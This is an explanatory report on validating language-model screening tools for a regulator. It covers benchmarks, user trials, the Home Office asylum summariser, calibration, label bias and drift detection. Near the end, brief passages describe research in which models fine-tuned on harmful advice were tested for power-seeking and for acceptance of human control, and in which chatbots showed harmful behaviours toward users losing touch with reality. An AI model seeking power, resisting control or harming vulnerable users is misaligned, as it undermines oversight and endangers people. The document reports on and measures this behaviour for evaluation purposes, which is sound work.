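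Benchmarks are still useful because they take little work to run, and a regulator with twelve candidate models can't label enough reports to test all of them thoroughly. A low score is often more informative than a high one. A model that can't find a stated fact in a fifty-page document is unlikely to find the serious incident in a fifty-page report, but a model that can find the fact may still fail to recognize that it describes a danger. Before rejecting a model, the regulator should look at some of the items it failed, because it may have lost marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong form. In Bean and colleagues' review, 21% of benchmarks required a particular output format.

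A benchmark tests every candidate on the same items under the same scoring rules, but only if the same people run all the tests, because suppliers' published scores may come from different prompts and settings.

The regulator can check whether a benchmark's ranking is useful for its own purposes by testing the same tools on its own reports. Five tools can finish in 120 different orders, so if five tools were tested, an exact match with the benchmark's order would be unlikely by chance. A match would give the regulator some reason to use that benchmark to shortlist tools next time, though it should check again once newer models could have been trained on the benchmark's items.

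The third use is to detect changes. If the supplier updates the model and its score on the same 1,000 items falls from 92% to 88%, something has changed, whether or not the benchmark resembles the regulator's work. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update that corrects 30 old errors and introduces 30 new ones leaves the score the same. The team should therefore compare the answers item by item.

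### Official advice in 2026

On 30 January 2026 NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Its voluntary practices fall into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, as an incomplete list of its announcements at that time included none.

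*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's main advice. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then record whether each benchmark measures it directly or is a proxy for it. They should report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft gives particular attention to internet access during a test, since a model that can search may find the answers.

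NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks especially to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". They work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time. They are less suitable when quality is subjective, conditions keep changing or people work with the model. A benchmark could represent part of incident-report screening, because screening has a yes-or-no answer, but it could not show how assessors behave once they have the flags. In a list of research questions, NIST says that people have "unjustifiably generalized" some results beyond the test setting, and asks how well general problem-solving scores predict performance on specific tasks. A supplier's brochure is therefore unlikely to establish that a high general score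 predicts good performance on a specific task.

NIST has also been developing broader methods. NIST (2025) describes a pilot that combined model testing with field testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. In August 2026, NIST introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, organisations that follow it state their objectives before deciding what to measure.

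The Princeton researchers wanted AI 800-2 to distinguish tools that assist people from tools that replace them, because 90% accuracy may be enough to assist people but too low to replace them. For the same reason, a benchmark score is much stronger support for using the regulator's tool to order the queue than for using it to screen.

The International Network's document builds on NIST's draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and completed the document in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network advises evaluators to read the test items themselves, check that the difficulty suits the purpose, and look for a baseline such as human performance, because without one nobody can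 tell whether 10% is a poor score. It also warns that automatic scoring tempts evaluators to measure what a machine can easily mark. The regulator, for example, might count correctly extracted dates because it is harder to score whether a system recognises a near miss.

The International Network also recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. The regulator has 138 labelled serious reports, so this split would leave only 28 to 41 for the final test, far too few for its criterion. It would do better to tune on a small set and keep most of the reports for the test.

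The document excludes from its scope both the interpretation of results and human uplift studies, which measure whether AI helps people do a task better. An evaluator could follow all of its advice and produce a sound score, but the buyer would still have to work out what the score meant for the job.

### When a supplier quotes a score

An analyst at the regulator who receives the 94% figure can begin by asking for the details behind it.

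| Question for the supplier | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which model version, prompt and settings produced the score? | The product uses a cheaper model or less reasoning |
| How many attempts did the model get at each item? | Several, with credit if any of them was right |
| How many versions or prompts did you try before reporting this one? | Nobody kept count |
| Did the benchmark come out before the model's training ended? | Yes, and nobody has tried fresh items |
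| How many items were there, and what is the margin of error? | There were few items, or nobody calculated a margin |
| What were recall and the false-alarm rate? | The supplier has only accuracy |
| May we see the items and the model's answers? | No |

The number of attempts allowed per item can greatly change a score. A model with an independent 50% chance of answering each item correctly on each attempt would score about 50% with one attempt, but about 97% if it had five and needed only one success. The incident-report tool gives only one answer, so a five-attempt score would overstate how often it is right.

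If the answers are satisfactory, the analyst can run a small local test before the regulator commits to a full one. The files of past investigations should supply 50 reports that everyone agrees were serious. A tool with a true recall of 85% would miss 13 or more of them only about 3% of the time, so 13 or more misses are enough to reject the tool. Incidents that led to an investigation are probably easier to recognise than those that nobody followed up, so failing this test is even stronger evidence against the tool.

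The analyst should also run the tool on 1,000 random recent reports and count how many it flags and how many it declines. This requires no labelling. Assessors can read 3,000 of every 100,000 reports, which is equivalent to 30 in this sample. If the tool flags 60, it would send them about 6,000 of every 100,000, twice as many as they can read, and the regulator can reject the tool or ask the supplier to adjust it.

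These checks can justify rejecting a tool but not approving it. If the tool misses five of the 50 serious reports, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, and the reports were not a random sample. The tool still has to meet the regulator's criterion on a random sample of the regulator's own reports, and the supplier's 94% figure should not count towards the result.

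## Testing the tool with its users and in the analysis it feeds

A tool can meet its pass criterion on the test reports and still fail once people use it. Suppose the regulator lets assessors ask the tool questions about a flagged report. An assessor in a hurry may leave an important detail out of a question, accept a wrong answer because it is well written, or ignore a right one because the last three were useless. The test set can't reveal these problems because it contains only reports and reference answers. It also can't show what happens when an analyst counts the flags and treats the total as the number of serious incidents.

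### Comparing people with and without the tool

A basic user trial is an experiment in which comparable users do the same task on cases with known answers, some users with the tool and some without it. The team measures how often they are right, how long they take and what kinds of error they make. The team should assign users at random, because if the keenest assessors volunteer to use the tool, any difference in results may only reflect their keenness. O'Brien warns that users may check facts less carefully over time, which a one-hour trial would miss.

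The team should score the tool alone on the same cases. Suppose assessors working alone classify 80 of 100 difficult reports correctly, and the tool alone classifies 90 correctly. When assessors use the tool, they overrule it on 15 reports, correcting 5 errors and introducing 10. They finish with 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 correct, which is better than the assessors alone but worse than the tool alone. The team can see the five-point gain from the final score, but it needs the record of who overruled what to see that assessors are rejecting too many right answers.

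Some published trials have weaker designs. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, before and after getting a model's help. Any improvement could come partly from thinking about each case twice. In a crossover design, each assessor would instead handle half the reports with the tool and the other half without it, and half of the assessors would start with the tool.

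### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a trial at Oxford that compared models alone with people using them. In the trial, reported in the 2025 preprint *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 1,298 members of the British public each received written medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had prepared. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

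| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About the same as people using a model |

The transcripts suggest that people missed the right answer at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. One person with a gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. Second, when a model did mention a relevant condition, about half of the users didn't include it in their answer. The models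 typically suggested more than one condition, and users had no good way to tell which was right.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, so a team relying on them would have greatly overestimated how well real people would do.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully. All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask about missing details. That would help with incomplete descriptions, but users might still ignore a good answer.

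### Trials with doctors

Professional training doesn't always solve the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors with a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors with the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, which could also be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

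Other trials have found large benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* may help explain why results differ between trials. In that study, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. A trial on new recruits could therefore overstate how much the tool would help the regulator's experienced assessors.

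*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of this kind have used written cases instead of live consultations. Written cases suit the regulator better than they suit a hospital, because the regulator's assessors work from written reports.

### The Home Office pilot

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has tested a tool that summarises interview transcripts, some of which exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases in 2024. The first had 60 caseworkers with the tool and 15 without it, and the second had 45 with it and 15 without. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool reported reviewing transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average.

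Quality reviewers upheld a similar proportion of sampled decisions in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had neither helped nor harmed decisions. That evidence is weak, because even if the reviewers had read every logged case, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), also found the reviews unreliable. When senior caseworkers checked the quality reviewers' work, they found only 28% of their assessments satisfactory in the year to March 2025.

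A more important limitation of the pilot for validation is that specialists checked every summary before use and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a full expert check, and could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the errors themselves.

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026 without keeping that check. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that departmental experts examined only about 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but took its figures from ministers' answers and freedom-of-information responses. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of the 203 sampled summaries failed a first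 assessment. Experts assessed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed that too, or 15% of the original sample.

Those rates aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the standard was different. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's rule that a summary fails if it is not useful for orientation or has a low score for factual consistency. The experts also score whether it omits the most important facts, but a poor score for omissions can't make it fail. A summary could be accurate in every sentence, leave out an episode of torture and still pass if the reviewer found it useful.

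The same pilot tested a second tool, which answers questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. It reportedly saved 37 minutes per case, and 79% of the 39 users who answered a survey were confident that its answers were accurate. By July 2025 the tool was in general use, and Tuckett found that its reliability "varied". In the inspector's survey that summer, 138 decision makers rated the AI tools they had used, and 52% agreed that the information was accurate and relevant. This is a good reason to repeat a user trial after rollout, though it doesn't prove that the tool got worse, because some respondents were rating other tools.

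### Whether human review catches the errors

Ministers have answered concerns about the summaries by pointing to the role of caseworkers. In a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*), the minister responsible described the tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim. According to Illingworth, ministers also say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were previously spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record.

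That goes a little too far, because a caseworker might read the whole transcript once and then use the summary as a reminder instead of rereading it. Some users in the pilot described it as a refresher. But the logs recorded minutes, so they can't show which pages anyone read. A better test would give caseworkers transcripts with a decisive fact that the summary omits, and count how many find it.

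The small number of complaints isn't evidence that users catch errors either. Caseworkers could report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth says these reports are evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries. If the tool summarised most of the estimated 70,000 cases from that period and 15% of the summaries were unfit for use, there would have been about 10,000 bad summaries.

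Human review of the incident-report tool's output cannot recover the 200 missed reports, because assessors never open them. Recall would stay at 90% even if the reviewers made no mistakes, and adding a second reviewer for every flagged report would double the work without finding any of the 200.

Assessors can catch errors when they review the summaries of flagged reports. To measure how often they do, the team could plant 60 known errors in summaries over several weeks and correct each one before anyone acts on it. If assessors noticed 40, the estimated catch rate would be 67%, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 77%. At that rate, they would miss roughly 63 of the 190 faulty summaries estimated earlier. The team should include omissions among the planted errors and report the catch rate for omissions separately.

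### Calibration and sending uncertain cases to people

People could review more efficiently if the tool showed which of its answers were doubtful. Many tools give a confidence with each answer, but the number is useful only if it is calibrated. A tool is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

To check this, testers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average with the share that was actually right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

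ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *n*) × |stated confidenceᵦ − actual shareᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose the regulator's tool gives every report a probability of being serious, and the regulator knows the true answers.

| Group | Reports | Average stated probability | Truly serious | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,600 | 90% | 69% | 0.54 points |
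| Almost flagged | 7,400 | 1% | 2% | 0.08 points |
| The rest | 90,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.04 points |

The ECE is very low, at about 0.7 percentage points, but only 69% of the reports that the tool rates as 90% likely to be serious actually are. Harmless reports dominate the ECE average, as they do with accuracy, so the regulator should look at the groups separately.

The probabilities can determine which reports people read. If one missed serious report counts as much as 500 readings, as assumed earlier, people should read any report with more than a 1-in-500 chance of being serious. That rule covers the whole "almost flagged" group, and reading it would raise recall from 90% to 97.5%. But it would also bring the total to 10,000 readings, and assessors can manage only 3,000, so they could read only the 400 highest-scoring reports in the group. If the tool had stated an average probability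 of 0.1% for this group instead of 1%, the rule would have left most or all of the group unread, along with most of its 150 serious reports.

The regulator can often correct poor calibration by using labelled reports to convert the tool's probabilities, so that staff read "1%" as 2%. But calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. A tool that gave every report a 2% chance of being serious would have an ECE of zero on these reports, but it wouldn't help staff decide which ones to read.

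### How errors distort a count

Some of the regulator's staff will count flags, without opening any reports, to see whether serious incidents are becoming more or less common. Suppose the true share of serious reports falls from 2.0% to 0.5%, while the tool still flags 90% of serious reports and 0.82% of harmless ones.

| Share of all reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truly serious | 2.0% | 0.5% |
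| Serious and flagged | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| Harmless but flagged | 0.8% | 0.81% |
| All flagged | 2.6% | 1.26% |

Serious reports have fallen by 75%, but flags have fallen by only about 51% because the number of false alarms has hardly changed. An analyst who counted flags would therefore underestimate the safety campaign's effect.

The regulator can avoid most of this by counting the reports that assessors confirm as serious. If assessors judge every flagged report correctly, that count falls from 1,800 to 450 in every 100,000, and this 75% fall is correct. Both counts are still 10% too low because the tool misses some serious reports. Many organisations, however, have no confirmed count because they use a language model to label a million documents so that nobody has to read them.

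A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests can help. Let *π* be the true share of serious reports, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless reports that the tool flags. The flagged share, *q*, consists of serious reports that the tool finds and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

*q* = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

Solving for the true share gives:

*π* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

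For the second period, this is (1.262% − 0.816%) ÷ (90% − 0.816%), or 0.5%.

The formula assumes that *r* and *f* are accurate and still apply to the reports being counted. It also works only if *r* is larger than *f*, since a tool that flags serious and harmless reports equally often provides no information. When serious reports are rare, a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. If the regulator had estimated *f* from a random sample of 6,900 reports, the corrected share would range from roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. If the tool began flagging 1% of harmless reports without anyone noticing, the formula would give 0.7% instead of 0.5%. The result is negative when the tool flags fewer reports than the expected number of false alarms.

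### Correcting with a fresh random sample

Prediction-powered inference, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains, combines a model's labels for a large collection with human labels for a smaller part of it. It doesn't rely on old error rates. Suppose assessors label a random 4,000 of the new reports without seeing the tool's flags, and find 33 false alarms and two missed serious reports. The tool has then flagged a net 31 too many, or 0.78% of the sample. Subtracting this from the 1.26% flagged in the whole collection gives an estimate that 0.49% of the reports are serious.

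This works even if the tool is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias directly. The human labels still have to be correct, and the sample has to be random, or at least give every report a known chance of selection. A team that labels only the reports the tool is least confident about will miss the errors the tool makes with high confidence.

The tool's labels don't always make the estimate more precise. These are approximate 95% margins of error with 4,000 human labels:

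| Method | True share 2.0% | True share 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.43 points | 0.22 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.31 points | 0.29 points |
| The same, with the best weight on the tool's labels | 0.27 points | 0.18 points |

When 0.5% of reports are serious, the tool makes more errors than there are serious reports, so the basic method does worse than using the human labels alone. Later versions solve this by giving the tool's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Beyond Hard Labels* also reports that keeping the model's probabilities, rather than converting them to single labels, can give a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels.

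### When the labels change the finding

Besides counting, analysts often want to compare groups, for example to see whether inspected companies report fewer serious incidents than uninspected ones. The tool's errors usually make a real difference look smaller when they are equally common in both groups, but they can make it look larger or reverse it when they are more common in one.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, demonstrate this with a simulated study of whether an antibiotic causes a side effect. The true effect is 1.0 on the study's scale. A labeller with 85% accuracy and random errors gives an estimate of 0.62. A second labeller is 93.6% accurate but misses more side effects among patients who took the drug, and gives 0.37. A third is 93.8% accurate but misses more among those who didn't, and gives 1.43. The least accurate labeller comes closest to the true effect, though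 only slightly closer than the third.

Yang and Wang had eight language models score essays from a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 pupils. Human graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44. Every model's scores also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores agreed best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second study, about whom Russian state television credits for good economic news and blames for bad, results from some models reproduced the original finding and results from others suggested the opposite.

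In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from a language model lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, first with the human labels and then with each model's. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. GPT-4o's labels produced a statistically significant effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, missed a real effect in 32%, and reversed one in 4%. A dishonest researcher could have reversed 68% of the real effects by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt.

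The 31% probably overstates how bad the labels are, because a conclusion counts as wrong if a result crosses the usual significance threshold, even when the estimate barely moves. Errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also more than a year old. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (November 2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, still found that the choice of labelling method could reverse the direction of a result. They add that critics often hold models to a stricter standard than people, since another team of human labellers might also have changed the findings.

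Adding more data doesn't remove bias. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) warns that in a very large sample "the bias stays while the standard error vanishes", so a wrong answer comes with a narrow margin of error. Human labels do help. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels used alone kept false findings to around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30% to 40%. Corrections similar to prediction-powered inference brought false findings down to the intended level, but raised the share of real effects missed by as much as 60 percentage points. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found that correction makes estimates less precise, and recovered much of the lost precision by combining several models.

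To find out whether inspections work, the regulator should draw random samples of reports from inspected and uninspected companies and have two assessors label each report under a written rule. The assessors should not know which companies were inspected, because someone who expects inspections to work may read an inspected company's borderline report more generously.

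## Detecting drift and deciding when to validate again

A validation result describes one version of a tool on documents from one period. Drift is any change in the documents, the meaning of the labels or the tool that can make that result out of date. Suppose the regulator's tool passed its test in January. By December, companies may be using a new report form, the regulator may have widened its definition of "serious", and the supplier may have replaced the model.

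### What can change

| Change | Example at the regulator | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of document | Drone operators start reporting "flyaways", meaning drones they have lost control of | The tool doesn't recognise the danger |
| Prevalence | A safety campaign cuts the share of serious reports from 2% to 0.5% | More of the flags are false alarms |
| Meaning of a label | The regulator decides that every lithium battery fire is serious | Some old reference answers become wrong |
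| Model | The supplier points the same model name at a newer version | Recall or false alarms change in either direction |
| Prompt, retrieval or intake | A colleague shortens the prompt, or a new scanner saves some pages sideways | The model gets different text or instructions |

Researchers usually call a change in the inputs "dataset drift" and a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer "concept drift". *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the examples of new laboratory instruments, which shift the readings, and new treatment guidelines, which change the outcomes that go with the same readings. The battery rule is an example of concept drift because the same report of a battery fire could be harmless on Monday and serious on Tuesday.

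A change in prevalence can make a tool look worse even when its error rates stay the same. If a safety campaign cuts the share of serious reports from 2% to 0.5%, the tool flags 1,262 of every 100,000 reports, of which 450 are serious. Precision falls from 69% to about 36%. Assessors then dismiss nearly two of every three flags, and they may start to dismiss them too quickly. If prevalence instead rose to 4%, the tool would flag about 4,400 reports, but assessors can read only 3,000.

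Recall can also fall because the mix of reports changes, even if the tool stays the same. The tool finds about 94% of serious reports from companies but only 20% of those from the public. If the public's share of serious reports rose from 5% to 20%, perhaps because the regulator launched a phone app, overall recall would fall from 90% to about 79%.

### What each kind of monitoring can miss

The team can look for drift without labels by comparing incoming reports with those from the test period. It can track their length, languages and most common words, and the share that are scans. This would quickly reveal the drone reports but not the battery rule, which doesn't change the reports.

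A more sensitive version trains a small classifier to tell old reports from new ones. The team gives it equal numbers of each, then tests it on reports it hasn't seen. If it is right about half the time, it has found no difference. If it is right 80% of the time, the team can look at which words it relies on. These may reflect harmless changes, such as the year or a company's new letterhead, so the team should strip out dates and standard headings before training. The classifier can't show whether the tool is still accurate on the new reports.

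Tracking the tool's output takes even less work. If 2,000 reports arrive each week, the tool should flag about 52, and chance alone would rarely take the weekly number below 31 or above 73. A small shift in the flag rate can keep the weekly number within those limits for months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can reveal such a shift by adding up each week's departure from the expected number, so that a long run of weeks with 45 flags stands out. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several uses of these charts for clinical AI, mostly with medical images.

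Flag counts show that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. A weekly count may be lower than usual because the tool's recall has halved or because the number of serious incidents has halved.

| | Ordinary week | Recall halves | Serious incidents halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reports received | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Reports flagged | 52 | 34 | 34 |
| Flags that assessors confirm | 36 | 18 | 18 |
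| Serious reports missed | 4 | 22 | 2 |

The regulator sees only the two middle rows, which are identical for the bad week and the good one.

Rerunning a fixed set of known cases each week would help detect a fall in recall caused by a new model, because the tool would start to get some of those cases wrong. It would not help if the tool were unchanged and new serious reports had become harder to recognise, because the tool would still give the same answers on the old cases.

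The only way to detect harm from every kind of change is to have people read a fresh random sample and apply the current definition. Assessors already read the flagged reports, so the sample should come from the unflagged ones. Suppose they read 500 a month, which takes one reader 50 hours, and investigate whenever a month's sample contains four or more serious reports. At 90% recall, they would find about one a month and would investigate needlessly about one month in fifty. If recall fell to 45%, they would find an average of between five and six a month and have about an 80% chance of noticing the fall in any given month. If recall fell only to 80%, that chance would be about 15%. The regulator can detect smaller falls by combining several months, but it then learns of them later.

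Some organisations can check predictions against outcomes that become known later. *Anna*, a platform that runs classifiers on veterinary records, retrieves the final diagnoses at regular intervals, such as every six months, and uses GPT-4o to compare them with the classifiers' predictions. An expert reviews the disagreements, and people also check a subset of the model's decisions. This works because a sick animal usually gets a diagnosis whatever the classifier predicted. The regulator could do the same with its investigation findings only if it also investigated some incidents that the tool had not flagged.

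### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Many people first heard about drift in language models from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. The tasks included deciding whether a number is prime and counting the "happy numbers" in a range, which takes repeated simple arithmetic.

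| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

The prompt asked the models to reason step by step. On the prime number questions, GPT-4's responses averaged 638 characters in March but only about four in June, when it usually gave just its final answer. Results on the other tasks were mixed, with GPT-4 improving at questions that required it to combine several facts.

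After a study compared GPT-4's behaviour in March and June, journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. In the first version of the study, the prime test used only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 non-prime numbers, they found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, and was about equally bad at the task both times. The study had also marked GPT-4's code as failing if the model put extra text around it, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

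Chen and colleagues then added 500 numbers that were not prime, which produced the figures in the table. The June version answered "not prime" for almost every number, so its 51.1% was little more than the 50% it would have scored by always giving that answer. The March version did well on both primes and non-primes, but many of the added numbers were easy, such as even numbers. The critics had left out numbers with small factors. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore depends on which numbers the testers choose. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

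The critics were right about ability, but they also accepted that a change in behaviour can break a product as badly as a change in ability. If the regulator's model merely began to word its answers differently, code that expects exactly "SERIOUS" would flag nothing. The dispute also shows why the known cases should include harmless reports. If every known case were serious, a tool that had started flagging everything would seem to have improved.

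### Changes in hosted models since then

The 2023 study compared two versions that OpenAI had released under different dates, so it is not evidence of unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for those. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models from 10 providers and requested one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers compared the averages for successive 24-hour periods and recorded a change only when the gap was far larger than usual for that model.

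In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about one per model per year. None were in OpenAI's 19 models, and 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. About four-fifths of the models they monitored were open-weight, so this is only weak evidence that such models change more often. Still, choosing an open-weight model doesn't guarantee stability if another company runs it. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

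The method costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for an hourly test on 100 algebra questions. But it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and on one large gateway, providers did so for 23% of the reachable models. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a harmful change from a harmless one. The regulator could run the known cases whenever the method detects a change.

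When a provider hides the probabilities, users can check other signals. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) counts how many different "system fingerprints" (codes that some services return with each answer) appear in one conversation. More than one can mean that the gateway has switched models without telling the user. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other changes that a user might not hear about, including further training, storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money, and edits to the provider's standing instructions.

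Some unannounced changes may be large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared how chatbots behave in long conversations with users who may be losing touch with reality. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October, a model with the same name showed the reverse. A different team ran the August test, so the set-up might explain part of the difference, but this is less likely because GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

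*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing a model with itself to tell a real change from noise. Two samples from an unchanged model should show no difference on average, and the spread of the differences shows how large a change the test could miss. Kaplan altered two small models by training them on harmful medical or financial advice, then tested whether they sought power, accepted human control and refused harmful requests. In a preliminary run, the overall score didn't change even though some kinds of behaviour clearly had.

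One model that could reason before answering seemed unaffected until 90% of the medical advice in its training data was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan didn't test document screening, but a supplier might well reduce a model's reasoning to save money, so the regulator should run its known cases with the live tool's exact settings.

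### A clinical tool in use

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built a tool that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. On 263 older notes, its F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92. The team then ran it on 884 new notes over three months in 2025, without using its output in anyone's care. On these notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

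The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because the later scores also covered how severe each side effect was, whether the doctor attributed it to the treatment, and how certain the doctor was. Gallifant and colleagues think that new note templates, different writing habits and a wider range of cases explain the rest. Some of these differences may not be drift, because the older notes were a small, curated set that may never have resembled the hospital's routine notes. A silent trial is useful in either case, because it reveals the problem before anyone relies on the tool.

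It is hard to say how common such drops are. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found deterioration over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields, but warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will deteriorate.

### Testing an update

If the regulator pins the live tool to an exact model version and keeps the prompt, retrieval index and intake software under version control, it can run the old and new versions on the same cases before it switches. Suppose the regulator has 1,000 known cases, half of them serious.

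| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 906 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 34 |

Accuracy has fallen from 94.6% to 92.6%. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain the fall. It ignores the 940 cases on which the versions are both right or both wrong, because those can't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 60 cases would be as likely to be newly right as newly wrong, like the toss of a coin. With *b* newly wrong and *c* newly right, the test statistic is:

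(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 20)² ÷ 60 = 6.67

A value this large or larger would occur by chance about 1% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.01), so the new version is very probably worse on cases like these. A test that treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 1,000 cases would give *p* ≈ 0.07, and the team might have dismissed the fall as luck.

The team should repeat the test on the serious reports alone. Suppose that, among the cases that changed, the new version misses 36 serious reports that the old version found and finds 16 that the old version missed. Recall has then fallen from 90% to 86%, and the new version is no better on harmless reports, so the regulator should keep the old version.

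An update may be unsafe even if the measured drop in recall could be due to chance. Suppose that, of 500 serious reports, the new version missed 12 that the old one found and found 8 that it missed. The *p*-value would be about 0.37, but the 95% confidence interval would include a loss of recall of up to 2.5 percentage points. The regulator should decide in advance how much recall it is willing to lose, and accept an update only if the whole interval is below that limit. With a limit of 2 points, for example, it would reject this update.

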